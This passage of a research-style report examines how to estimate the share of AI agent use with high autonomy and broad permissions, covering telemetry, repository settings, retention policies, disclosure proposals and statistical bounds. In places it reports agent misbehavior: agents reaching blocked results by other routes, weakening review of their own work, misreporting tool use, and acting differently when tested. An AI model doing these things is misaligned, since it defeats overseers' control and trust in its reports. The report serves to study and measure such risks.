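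OpenRouter's customers are also unlikely to be typical. The service appeals to people who want to compare models or switch between them, and a company that buys directly from one developer does not appear in the data. The breakdown by subject uses only about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who shared data in return for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters, which for an agent may contain only its standing instructions. The records also do not show which actions a tool could take or whether anyone approved them.

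### Permission settings in public repositories

Programmers often store an agent's settings files in the same repository as their code, and some of these files list commands the agent may run without asking. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using these files to compare repositories where agents have high autonomy with those where people supervise them more closely.

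Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined such files in 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were working agent setups, and the rest were collections of reusable instructions called skills. They found that:

- 2.5% of setups let the agent run any shell command, or gave broad access to a program that can run other code, such as Python
- 3.8% had a skill that approves broad use of tools while it is active
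- 6.2% had at least one of the two

These figures are far below those from Anthropic's telemetry, in which between 24% and 48% of active command-line users had given Claude Code almost free use of the shell. The main reason is probably that programmers can store personal permissions outside the project, where a scan of the repository will not find them. Researchers could also search the separate repositories where some people publish their personal settings, but those people are probably unusual too.

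The result also depends on which setups are counted. Only 533 of them contained settings files or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points), and 12.6% of those 533 had broad permission to run commands.

A line in a settings file may also have no effect. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that if a project's settings file specifies bypass mode, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead. Kapner and colleagues trace this rule to a particular version, so the effect of the same line changed with an update. A scan that counted settings files that specify bypass mode would now classify some closely supervised sessions as unsupervised.

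Kapner and colleagues made a similar mistake themselves. Their scanner treated permission to use "find", a command that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because "find" can start other programs. But Claude Code does not automatically approve that use of "find". A second program written to check the scanner contained the same error. Correcting the error reduced the number of repositories with broad permission to run commands from 83 to 67.

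A missing settings file is just as hard to interpret, because products have different defaults. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project by default, while OpenAI's Codex takes the opposite approach. Two repositories with no permission settings could therefore have very different levels of supervision.

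These results also depend on how the repositories were selected. Kapner and colleagues found them through public lists, marketplaces and labels, which favors people who advertise their agent tools, and left out projects with only a few agent files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched more broadly, covering 10,008 repositories at different levels of popularity, and found agent configuration files in only 8.5% of them. People working on the others may still run agents with personal settings.

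### Agents that run on a schedule

Public data are unusually good for measuring one kind of non-interactive use, which most of the developers' own studies leave out. GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature runs an agent on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new bug report. A single file describes the agent's task, trigger, permissions and allowed outputs.

*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,014 of these workflows from 5,051 public repositories, with records of 4.1 million runs. GitHub deletes the detailed logs after at most 90 days, so the researchers saved those still available and obtained logs with some content for 6,040 workflows.

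Of these workflows, 79% ran on a schedule at least once, but scheduled runs produced only 45% of the logs. Workflows that respond to events can run much more often. In one category, whose workflows respond to proposed code changes, 1% of the workflows produced 13% of the logs.

The number of runs overstates how much work agents did. About two-thirds of the log files the researchers downloaded were empty. Of the 2,900 empty files they examined, nearly all showed only jobs that GitHub had skipped. Counting all 4.1 million records as agent sessions would include many in which no agent ran.

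*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes scheduled agents in the repository for Microsoft's .NET software. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failed tests and files reports. Another reads the reports, attempts repairs, and submits them as drafts. These agents have high autonomy, but a person can review a repair before it becomes part of the software.

The logs also show limits that are not in the workflow file. In a Microsoft Azure repository, the settings blocked an agent from proposing a change, so the agent saved the change elsewhere and filed a report. A maintainer later revised and accepted the work. In another case, an agent was refused permission to run a command and published its result by a different method. Researchers could use such logs to study how agents respond to restrictions, although the logs often omit some of the agent's actions. The results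 would apply to public software projects that use this one feature.

### Product documentation and agent code

When a product's settings and logs are private, outsiders can still read its documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, whose latest edition appeared in February 2026, records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. It rates autonomy on the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, in which the user's role ranges from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5.

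Chat assistants mostly fall between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, a person closely directs the design of an agent, but the deployed agent often runs at levels 3 to 5 and starts automatically when, for example, an email arrives. The researchers found no documented way to stop the agents in four of the 30 products, even though those agents run autonomously.

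These ratings describe what a product allows. The researchers did not test the agents' behavior, and they rated the most capable version where customers can build their own agents. For instance, HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but customers can let them run in the background without it. The index does not measure how many customers allow this.

The index also counts each product once, however many people use it, and excludes specialized agents and companies' internal ones. The researchers asked every developer to correct its entry, but only four of their 30 requests drew substantive comments. The index is therefore a good guide to which arrangements exist, but not to how common they are.

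Source code can show more precisely when an agent consults a person. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* tests this approach on ten public applications built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for creating agents. Three raters scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it can affect, how its agents interact, whether they consult a person, and how easily someone can monitor them. Some of the evidence is explicit, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

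Eight applications could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the computer they ran on, and seven never consulted the user. Five had all three properties, according to their individual scores. The totals alone would allow any number from two to seven, and multiplying the shares, as if the properties were unrelated, would give about four.

Ten applications are far too few for a general estimate, but this is one of the few public sources that measure both autonomy and permissions for the same agents. Some of the five, such as AutoGen Studio, are also platforms for building other agents, and those agents may have tighter limits. The raters agreed fairly well about how involved humans were but poorly about what actions the agents could take, because developers can add tools from outside AutoGen that are easy to miss in the code.

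## What privacy and commercial secrecy withhold

Companies keep most records of agent use private, so outsiders rely on downloads, settings files and volunteers' transcripts. Even if companies opened their records, gaps would remain, because the facts needed to put an agent's action in context are usually scattered among several organizations, and nobody records some of them.

### Who can observe one refund

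Suppose again that an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A software company built the agent and runs it on a model accessed through a cloud host. A customer writes that a $240 blender arrived broken. The agent proposes a full refund, and an employee clicks "approve". The agent's software then uses the shop's payment credential to send the refund request to a payment company, which moves the money.

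| Party | Prompt and proposed refund | Payment credential | Employee's approval | Movement of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only if the host passes them on | No | Only if the host passes on a conversation that mentions it | At most the result reported to the model |
| Cloud host | During processing, and later if the settings keep them | No, unless it also runs the agent's software | Only if the conversation mentions it | Only the result reported to the model |
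| Company that built the agent | Usually | Usually, because its software uses it | If its software asks for the approval | The payment company's confirmation |
| Shop | If the builder supplies logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its accounts |
| Regulator | By request or after a report | By request or after a report | By request or after a report | By request or after a report |
| Independent researcher | Only if someone shares them | Only if someone shares it | Only if someone shares it | Only if someone shares it |

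Only the shop could assemble all four facts without asking or compelling others to share information, and it knows only about its own refunds. The payment company handles refunds for many shops, whichever models they use. But *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outside service knows only about the requests it receives. Unless something in the request identifies an agent, the payment company can't tell this refund from one an employee entered.

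How a customer accesses a model also affects which company holds the conversation data. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many developers through Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS does not share customers' Bedrock content with the models' developers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a different product, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data. Two businesses could therefore run identical agents on Amazon's cloud and appear in different companies' records.

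A developer's study of its own traffic may therefore miss much of its model's use. The missing use widens the bounds on a context share, just as unmonitored traffic does inside an AI company.

### Facts that nobody records

No log will show that the employee approved the refund without reading the complaint, or that a manager agreed to it by phone. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which an employee replaces an agent's answer with their own. Detecting this requires linking the employee's action to the agent's output, and companies' systems often do not record that link.

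Other facts go unrecorded because nobody has turned on logging. Bedrock can save every request and response, along with the access role the caller used, but AWS leaves this off by default. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the desktop agent exports no events until an administrator chooses where to send them.

A subpoena or a researcher's visit cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. Companies can only record it from now on, so the context share for any month before they start will remain a guess.

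### Deleted and contractually closed data

Under a zero-retention agreement, a developer processes a request but does not store its content afterward. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out of those logs. Anthropic offers comparable terms for many uses of its API.

The strictest combinations leave almost nothing to study. If the shop's agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, AWS keeps no content, regardless of which setting the customer chooses, and Anthropic never receives it. Unless the shop or the agent's builder saves a copy, no record of the conversation remains once the refund is complete.

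In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

Many customers in regulated industries struggled to use models on these terms. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks scan the logs and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system a month earlier. OpenAI learns only the category and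 severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

These systems look for misuse, so they don't measure how much AI use falls into each context. An agent that issues 5,000 legitimate refunds overnight with nobody watching should trigger no alert.

Closed records also bias a study if the customers they cover use agents differently from other customers. Suppose zero-retention customers run 20% of sessions, and 5% of their sessions are high-autonomy and high-permission, compared with 1% of everyone else's. A study of the retained records would find 1%, but the true share would be 1.8%. If the zero-retention customers are instead mostly cautious banks and hospitals, and only 0.2% of their sessions are of this kind, the true share would be 0.84%.

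Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep usage statistics from Claude Code if the customer has metrics logging turned on. OpenAI also keeps audit logs of changes to API keys and service accounts. These logs show how an organization sets up access, but not what its agents do with that access.

A developer could count contexts without storing any conversations. Software would classify each request as it arrives, add one to a running total and discard the text. Chan and colleagues describe the same approach for safety monitoring, where a messaging app can filter out harmful messages without keeping a history of the chat. However, discarding the text would mean that nobody could later read a sample to estimate the classifier's error rate, or apply a better definition of supervision to old traffic. Customers' contracts would also have to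 allow the counting.

Agents that run on a developer's own servers leave more records, because the service has to store what the agent is doing. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and the agents endpoint of OpenAI's API does the same with its working data. Neither qualifies for zero retention. These records make hosted agents attractive to study, but customers who need strict confidentiality will run their agents elsewhere, so hosted sessions will underrepresent those customers.

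### Unanalyzed and unpublished results

Developers hold the records needed to calculate some useful figures that remain unpublished, such as Codex's running times by permission mode and Anthropic's count of tool calls by risk and autonomy score. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has never calculated such a figure or has kept it private. Readers have reason to suspect that a figure managers saw and chose not to publish looks bad or helps competitors, but one that nobody has calculated is no more likely to be embarrassing than reassuring. METR's pilot, in which companies decided which nonpublic facts could appear in print, left readers with the same uncertainty.

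A company's privacy promises may also discourage it from counting deployments. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that research runs never analyze a specific customer's behavior. To count deployments rather than conversations, software would have to group each customer's records, even if only the total left the system. It is unclear whether the promise allows this.

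### Models on private machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented servers or their own hardware. The model's developer then receives no prompts, tool calls or usage counts. If the shop runs its refund agent this way, the shop can log everything and the payment company receives the refund request, but nobody else needs to know that the agent exists.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help identify large deployments, because these use noticeable resources. This works less well for a small agent with dangerous permissions. Refunding every order in a shop's database, for example, takes little computing power. The method also misses agents running on privately owned machines. A user can also combine models from several providers into one agent, so that each provider sees only a part that looks ordinary.

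In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected a substantial fraction of agent activity to run through developers and other companies that serve models, because the most capable models were available only through them. The current fraction is unknown. Open-weight models handled a third of OpenRouter's tokens, but that figure doesn't measure use on private machines, because it covers only tokens that passed through OpenRouter.

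The services that agents act on offer a way around this problem. A payment company, email provider or code-hosting site receives agents' requests wherever the model runs, so if it could recognize agents, it could count private ones too. The count would be a minimum because it would miss agents built to avoid detection.

### Reasons for withholding

An agent's log can reveal more about a person than a chat does, because it may include their files, messages and purchases as well as their questions. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. A central archive of agent logs would be a powerful tool for surveillance by a company or a government.

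Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 business customers, and many work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, nonpublic financial information or drug-safety reports. If they send such material to another company that stores it, they may also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. A developer that published or shared transcripts for research would make these customers break their promises.

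Developers have security reasons both to keep records and to delete them. Stored logs may contain passwords and trade secrets, so they attract thieves. A detailed table showing which industries let agents move money without review would also help attackers choose targets. But a developer that deletes all its records immediately will find it harder to notice when someone is using a customer's stolen credentials.

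Competition affects what data developers retain as well as what they publish. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' terms. A developer that keeps more data for study than its rivals risks losing the customers who most need confidentiality.

These are strong reasons to withhold transcripts, customers' identities and figures for small groups, but much weaker reasons to withhold a single percentage for all of a developer's sessions. A competitor would learn little from the fact that 0.4% of sessions had high autonomy and broad permissions. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published figures of more commercial interest, such as growth in users and the industries that use their agents.

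### What organizations can log themselves

An organization that uses agents can avoid many of these obstacles by keeping its own records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which human employees do not do. The shop could log each proposed refund, the credential, the approval and the payment company's confirmation, and link them with one identifier.

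Products such as Cowork already record approval decisions, but the records are less detailed for some of the least supervised work. Scheduled Cowork tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud export only metadata, which omits the names of the MCP server and tool that the agent called. From this metadata alone, a company could count a scheduled agent's tool calls but could not tell whether the agent was using a calendar or a payment system. To find out, the company might have to look up the session through a separate compliance interface that Anthropic offers for auditing.

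When staff call on Claude in a channel of the workplace chat program Slack, the agent works under an identity shared by the whole organization. Anthropic therefore warns companies not to rely on the usual user fields to find out who made the request.

Young's *Adoption Telemetry* shows what a company can and cannot calculate from such records. It proposes a way to measure whether employees have changed how they work with AI, using data on who used the tool, how many turns each session had and whether the task succeeded. Young compares these data with a roster of everyone who has access, because people who never open the tool do not appear in the usage data. The method then sorts employees into five stages, from those who have never tried the tool to those who use it nearly every week.

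Young has tested the method only on simulated workforces and designed the test cases together with the thresholds. The results show that a computer can do the sorting, but not that the stages describe real employees correctly.

The schema's main limitation for measuring autonomy is that it counts only uses started by a person. Suppose the shop's 20 employees each launch the refund agent 10 times a day. If the shop then sets the agent to start automatically whenever a complaint arrives, the agent does the same work, but recorded launches fall from 200 a day to zero. Young acknowledges that recorded use would decline in the same way whether people had successfully delegated the work or abandoned the tool, and leaves autonomously triggered agents outside the method.

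To bring some of them back in, Young proposes a "disposition" field that records what happened to the agent's work: completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden by a person, escalated to a person, or abandoned. A scheduled run has a disposition even though nobody started it. The field would also help identify rubber-stamping. Under the current schema, an agent whose work nobody examines would look successful because it has a high completion rate and few overrides.

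Young has not implemented the field and found no published figures on how common each disposition is. The closest figures are vendors' claims that their customer-service agents resolve between 40% and 85% of cases on their own. Young regards these claims as marketing based on inconsistent definitions.

Even a complete set of dispositions would not be enough to calculate a context share. "Reviewed and accepted" does not show whether the employee looked at the refund before or after it was paid. The field also leaves out permissions, so a company would have to record separately whether the agent could issue refunds or only draft replies.

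### What a disclosure law would have to ask for

A law could require companies to reveal what they now withhold, but the common kinds of disclosure would not show what share of AI use involves high autonomy and broad permissions. A published safety plan describes what a company intends to do. Incident reports can be counted, but they don't give the total amount of use to compare that count with. A duty to keep logs preserves evidence for investigators but doesn't require anyone to count it.

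Rules about human oversight are more relevant, but a company may have trouble showing that it followed them. TinyFish, a software vendor, notes in its newsletter that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. It found that the AI conventions in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, have no field for a person's approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorized.

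To produce a usable figure, a law would have to specify a unit, such as the session, and define autonomy and permissions in a way companies could apply consistently. It would also have to cover internal and non-interactive use, which developers' published studies mostly leave out. Each company would then report how many sessions fell into each combination of autonomy and permissions, and how many it could not classify.

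### Identifiers and logs

Chan and colleagues assess several ways to make agents more visible. One is an agent identifier, a label that the provider attaches to an agent's outputs. It could be a line in the header of a request to another program, like the line that identifies a visitor's browser to a website. The label could indicate only that an agent sent the request, or it could point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions, goals and responsible companies.

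In the refund example, the payment company would receive the label with the request. Suppose it processes a million refunds in a month, 200,000 carry an agent label, and 50,000 of those have a card stating that the agent may act without approval. The company could report that such agents requested 5% of all refunds and 25% of those with an agent label. These figures are shares of refunds, not sessions, but they measure consequential actions directly and include agents running on private machines if their operators cooperate.

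The privacy risk grows with the detail. A bare label reveals little, but a unique identifier would let a payment company and an email provider combine their records and follow one person's agent across both. A card can also be false or out of date, and services may start refusing labeled agents, which would give operators a reason to drop the label. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support identifiers early in the technology's development, when agreeing on a common format should be easier.

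Activity logs can reveal far more, including the sequence of actions that led to the refund and whether the agent tried something else first. To detect slow or widespread effects, companies may have to keep the logs long after the agent has stopped running. Chan and colleagues propose matching the level of detail to the risk and giving each reader the least access that serves the purpose, from summary statistics to identifiable records. They cite US futures market regulators, who collect identifying information about traders above a certain volume.

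A similar threshold for agents might require full logs only when an agent can make large payments or delete records. This would protect most users' privacy, but calculating the share of sessions in which agents have these permissions would still require companies to count all other sessions, without logging their details.

The random session identifier proposed earlier for API traffic is the least demanding of these measures. It would still reveal which requests belong together, so a customer might reasonably want the developer to delete it after the count.

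### Shared fields, published tables and outside checks

Much of the missing information would fit into a few fields that contain no conversation at all. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* already define common records for agents' operations, such as creating an agent. A version suited to measuring contexts would also record:

- whether a person, a schedule or another program started the run
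- the most consequential kind of action that the agent's credentials allowed
- whether a person, a standing rule or an automated reviewer allowed each action
- the times of the approval and of the action

For the blender refund, the record might show that a customer's message started the run, the agent could send payments, and an employee approved the refund a minute before it went out. The main difficulty is agreeing on categories, since one company may call an action "consequential" that another considers routine. And the fields help outsiders only if organizations share the totals.

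Developers could publish such totals as a table, with levels of autonomy in the rows, levels of permission in the columns, and the share of sessions in each cell, along with the combined share of any suppressed cells. A table with three levels of each would have nine cells and reveal almost nothing about any customer. Preparing it would take some staff time, and publishing it might bring unfavorable press coverage. Readers would still have to trust the developer to label sessions correctly.

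Audited access addresses that weakness by letting outside researchers check how the developer defines a session, look for excluded traffic and compare a sample of labels with the original records. If customers' contracts prevent researchers from reading the records, they could use sessions from consenting customers or test sessions with known answers, though either would make the check somewhat less realistic. Before anyone sees the results, the developer should agree to publish the table, with exceptions only for specific privacy or security problems. Otherwise it could withhold an unwelcome number and still describe the study as independent.

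The new systems for monitoring confidential customers could extend such a table to traffic that developers cannot read. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems already run automated checks on logs that stay under the customer's control, so similar software could record answers to a few fixed questions about each session and send back only the counts. Small customers' counts would need protection, such as adding random noise or combining them with other customers' totals before the developer receives them. Neither company has said that it plans to do this, and customers who accepted automated scanning for misuse might not accept it for research. But the denominator would then include sessions from the bank or hospital without requiring it to hand over its transcripts.

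## Combining the sources into one estimate

Developers have not published a table of sessions by both autonomy and permissions, so estimating the share of use that is high in both requires combining figures that measure different things.

### Where the figures agree and conflict

| Question | Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised action | Anthropic, early 2026 | API tool calls with no visible human involvement | 27% |
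| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| | Yang, 2026 | Perplexity Computer sessions with no approval prompt | 75.8% |
| | Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Organizations whose agents are fully autonomous | 13% |
| | Illumio, October 2026 | Organizations where AI takes actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% |
| Broad permissions | Anthropic, early 2026 | API tool calls that seem irreversible | 0.8% |
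| | Anthropic, April 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions spent operating software | 21% |
| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Active command-line users with almost free use of the shell | 24% to 48% |
| | Kapner and colleagues, 2026 | Public agent setups that allow any shell command or the equivalent | 2.5% |
| | Stein, February 2026 | Downloads of public tools that can act | 65% |
| Both at once | JumpCloud, 2026 | Organizations that allow high-risk actions with no human involved | 26% |
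| | *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* | Public applications that can run any code, reach the internet and the computer, and never consult the user | 5 of 10 |

Different definitions explain most of the conflicts between the estimates. The 0.8% figure is for irreversible actions, while the 65% figure is for any tool that can act. In the surveys, the 13% figure is for full autonomy and the 70% figure is for at least some unsupervised action. The 2.5% figure is probably too low because public projects leave out personal settings.

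Agreement between sources can also mislead. The 27% and the 25% are close, but they measure different things. A bypass session adds to the 25% even when a programmer watches it and redirects the agent.

Weighting by the wrong unit can distort a combined estimate even within one dataset. Baumann and colleagues counted the security flaws in code from public sessions. Per 1,000 added lines, they found 0.12 new flaws when people wrote all the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.47 when agents wrote nearly everything. These groups made up 25%, 34% and 41% of sessions. Weighting the rates by those shares gives 0.27, but the reported overall rate is 0.13 because rates per line need to be weighted by each group's share of lines. For the overall rate to be that low, the commits written almost entirely by agents can contain only a few percent of the added lines.

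The sources still conflict on at least one point. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found that it does not. Baumann and colleagues also looked only at Claude Code and counted by turn, so the product and the unit don't explain the difference. The amount of code the agent wrote doesn't explain it either, since Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns regardless of that amount. Differences in users, tasks or dates might explain it.

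Only the last two rows of the table measure autonomy and permissions together. They count organizations and applications, so neither gives a share of use.

### Bounds on the overlap

Two separate shares do not determine how often both conditions hold. If A is the share of sessions with high autonomy and P is the share with high permissions, then

max(0, A + P − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(A, P)

The upper limit applies when every session in the smaller group is also in the larger one. The lower limit is above zero only if the two shares add up to more than 100%, because some sessions must then be in both groups.

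In Claude Code, for example, bypass mode can stand in for high autonomy and operating software for high permissions. With A at 25% and P at 21%, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 21% of sessions. If the two were independent, it would be 0.25 × 0.21, or 5.25%. The table shows how the result depends on the share of software-operating sessions that start in bypass mode, which is missing from the data. It uses an assumed misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions that meet both conditions.

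| Software-operating sessions that start in bypass mode | Share of all sessions with both | Misbehaviors per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 25%, the same as all sessions | 5.25% | 5.25 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 10.5 |
| All | 21% | 21 |

Treating high autonomy and broad permissions as independent gives a convenient reference point, but the actual overlap could be smaller or larger. People may be more careful with live systems, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would make the overlap smaller. But experienced users skip approval more often, and the overlap would be larger if they also do more of the deployment work, as they may.

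The two figures also come from different samples and different months, June 2026 for the 25% and April for the 21%. Over all seven months of the study that produced the 21%, operating software made up 17% of sessions. Using 17% instead would lower the maximum overlap to 17% and the estimate that assumes independence to 4.25%.

Both measures are imperfect stand-ins, since operating software can mean configuring a hobby project and a bypass session may run in an isolated environment.

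Breaking the shares down by a third variable can narrow the bounds without revealing any individual session. Suppose half of all sessions are hobby projects, of which 45% use bypass mode and 2% operate software. The other half are work sessions, of which 5% use bypass mode and 40% operate software. The overall shares are still 25% and 21%, but the overlap is now at most 2% of hobby sessions and 5% of work sessions, or 3.5% of all sessions.

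Measuring the overlap directly would be better still. Anthropic could sample 400 software-operating sessions at random and check their permission settings. If 15% had started in bypass mode, the overlap would be about 3.2% of all sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 3.9%.

### Contexts with no observed cases

A context that never appears in a sample may still exist. If its true share is p, the probability that it appears in none of n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n.

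For Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, the bound is about 3 in a million. If agents made a billion calls a day, the context could account for up to about 3,000 of them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behavior whose true rate is 0.003%.

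If Anthropic drew each call at random from all its traffic, the bound holds for the sampled period, even if a few customers made most of the calls. But a daily forecast applies the bound to later traffic, which may come from a different mix of customers. One company may run unattended payment agents that make 50,000 calls, while most others run no such agents. A million calls from 5,000 customers may therefore provide only about 5,000 independent chances to see the context for the forecast.

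A rough correction reduces the sample to an effective size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of sampled calls per customer, and ρ measures how alike one customer's calls are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than calls from different customers, and 1 if they all share the same context. Anthropic says only that its API serves thousands of customers, so the table uses an assumed 5,000 customers of equal size, with about 200 sampled calls each.

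| ρ | Effective sample | Upper bound on the share | Calls a day, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998,481 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | about 91,000 | 33 in a million | 33,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 600 in a million | 600,000 |

A sample with no cases from a context gives no direct evidence about ρ there, so an analyst has to borrow a value from similar contexts. Large customers make the problem worse, because if a company that makes 1% of all calls moved its agents into that context next month, that context's share of calls would jump to 1%.

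Clustering also affects contexts that do appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research group Transluce, searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that weakened the monitoring or review of their own work. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. Without that user, the overall rate of 1.9% might have been close to 1%.

Missed cases also raise the bound. If a classifier finds only 60% of the cases, the bound rises from 3 to 5 in a million. Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they searched ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a behavior only if it appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new behaviors that occur in more than about 29 in a million conversations, which is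 nearly seven times the simple bound for that sample size.

IT Brief UK reports zero highest-severity alerts among OpenAI's internal coding agents. If the 20 million trajectories were independent, the upper bound on the alert rate would be about 1 in 7 million. However, all of the trajectories came from one company's staff, and the bound doesn't cover incidents that the monitor missed.

None of this applies to contexts that a study excluded or suppressed, such as non-interactive sessions or clusters below an aggregation threshold, because their absence from the data does not mean that none occurred.

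### Matching test scenarios to usage

Even with an exact context share, the estimate will be wrong if the test scenario resembles only a small part of that context. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work in project folders, 64.6% of runs ended in harm. Applying that rate to the 5.25% overlap would imply harm in about 3,400 of every 100,000 Claude Code sessions. But every benchmark task presumably offers an opportunity for harm, and many real sessions may not.

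The missing factor is how often the scenario's important features occur within the context. If f is the fraction of sessions in the context that have these features, then

rate in the context = f × rate with the features + (1 − f) × rate without them

For example, an agent might misbehave in 1 in 10 runs when it finds an unprotected password that would let it get around a restriction, and in 1 in 100,000 runs otherwise. If only 1 in 10,000 runs in the context contains such a password, the overall rate there is about 2 in 100,000. Using the test result of 1 in 10 would overstate that rate 5,000-fold.

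*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) shows a milder form of the problem. It reports unsafe behavior in 49% to 73%, depending on the model, of the runs that reached a point where something unsafe could happen. About 35% to 49% of tasks failed before that point, often because the agent could not navigate a website or log in. If 40% of a model's runs failed early, an unsafe rate of 49% would fall to about 29% of all runs. More capable models should fail early less often, so their unsafe rate across all runs could rise even if they behave no worse after reaching that point.

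The choice of scenario also matters within a single industry. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two healthcare scenarios. Pooled across 12 models, the misalignment rate was 79.2% in the one about an administrator and 25.0% in the one about allocating resources. If a usage study reported only "healthcare agents", we couldn't tell which rate to apply.

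Transluce's results have the opposite problem. They average over all coding sessions, many of which have no review process that an agent could evade, so they understate the rate where review exists. If 20% of sessions had such a process, the overall rate of 1.9% would mean a rate of 9.5% in those sessions.

Testers can make it easier to match test scenarios to real usage by varying one condition at a time. Ruan and colleagues build scenarios from separate factors to find which conditions make an agent misbehave. A developer could then count how often those conditions occur in its logs. Ruan and colleagues also distinguish an agent's willingness to scheme from its ability to do so when given guidance. Only the results on willingness belong in a usage estimate, unless real users give similar guidance.

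No choice of weights corrects for a model that behaves differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell the two apart. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

### Published attempts at weighting

The simplest methods multiply a failure rate by the amount of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures as the number of queries times the failure rate per query. This treats all use as if it happened in one context. How models compare also depends on the definition of failure, for example whether it includes gibberish or only harmful replies.

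Williams and colleagues regenerated replies in real ChatGPT conversations. They avoid explicit weights because a uniform sample already contains each context in proportion to its use, apart from the traffic they excluded. Their forecasts were often close, but the largest error was 21-fold. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

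Across all 20 categories of misbehavior, the method did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less, although Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold if a model gains major new abilities.

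Simulation is harder for agents, because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff's use of Codex. Another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A model that compared real and simulated runs labelled the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was only 11.6%. The experiment covered only trajectories for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so it may not represent all internal use.

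Outsiders can try the same method on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and 95% of their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest, so these short, older chats are a poor substitute for current agent sessions.

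Researchers also build tests from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions. Baumann and colleagues list several, including *SWE-Together*, which turns sessions into tasks that an agent can do with a simulated user. The requests in these tests are more realistic, but the tests share the collection's bias toward programmers who publish their work.

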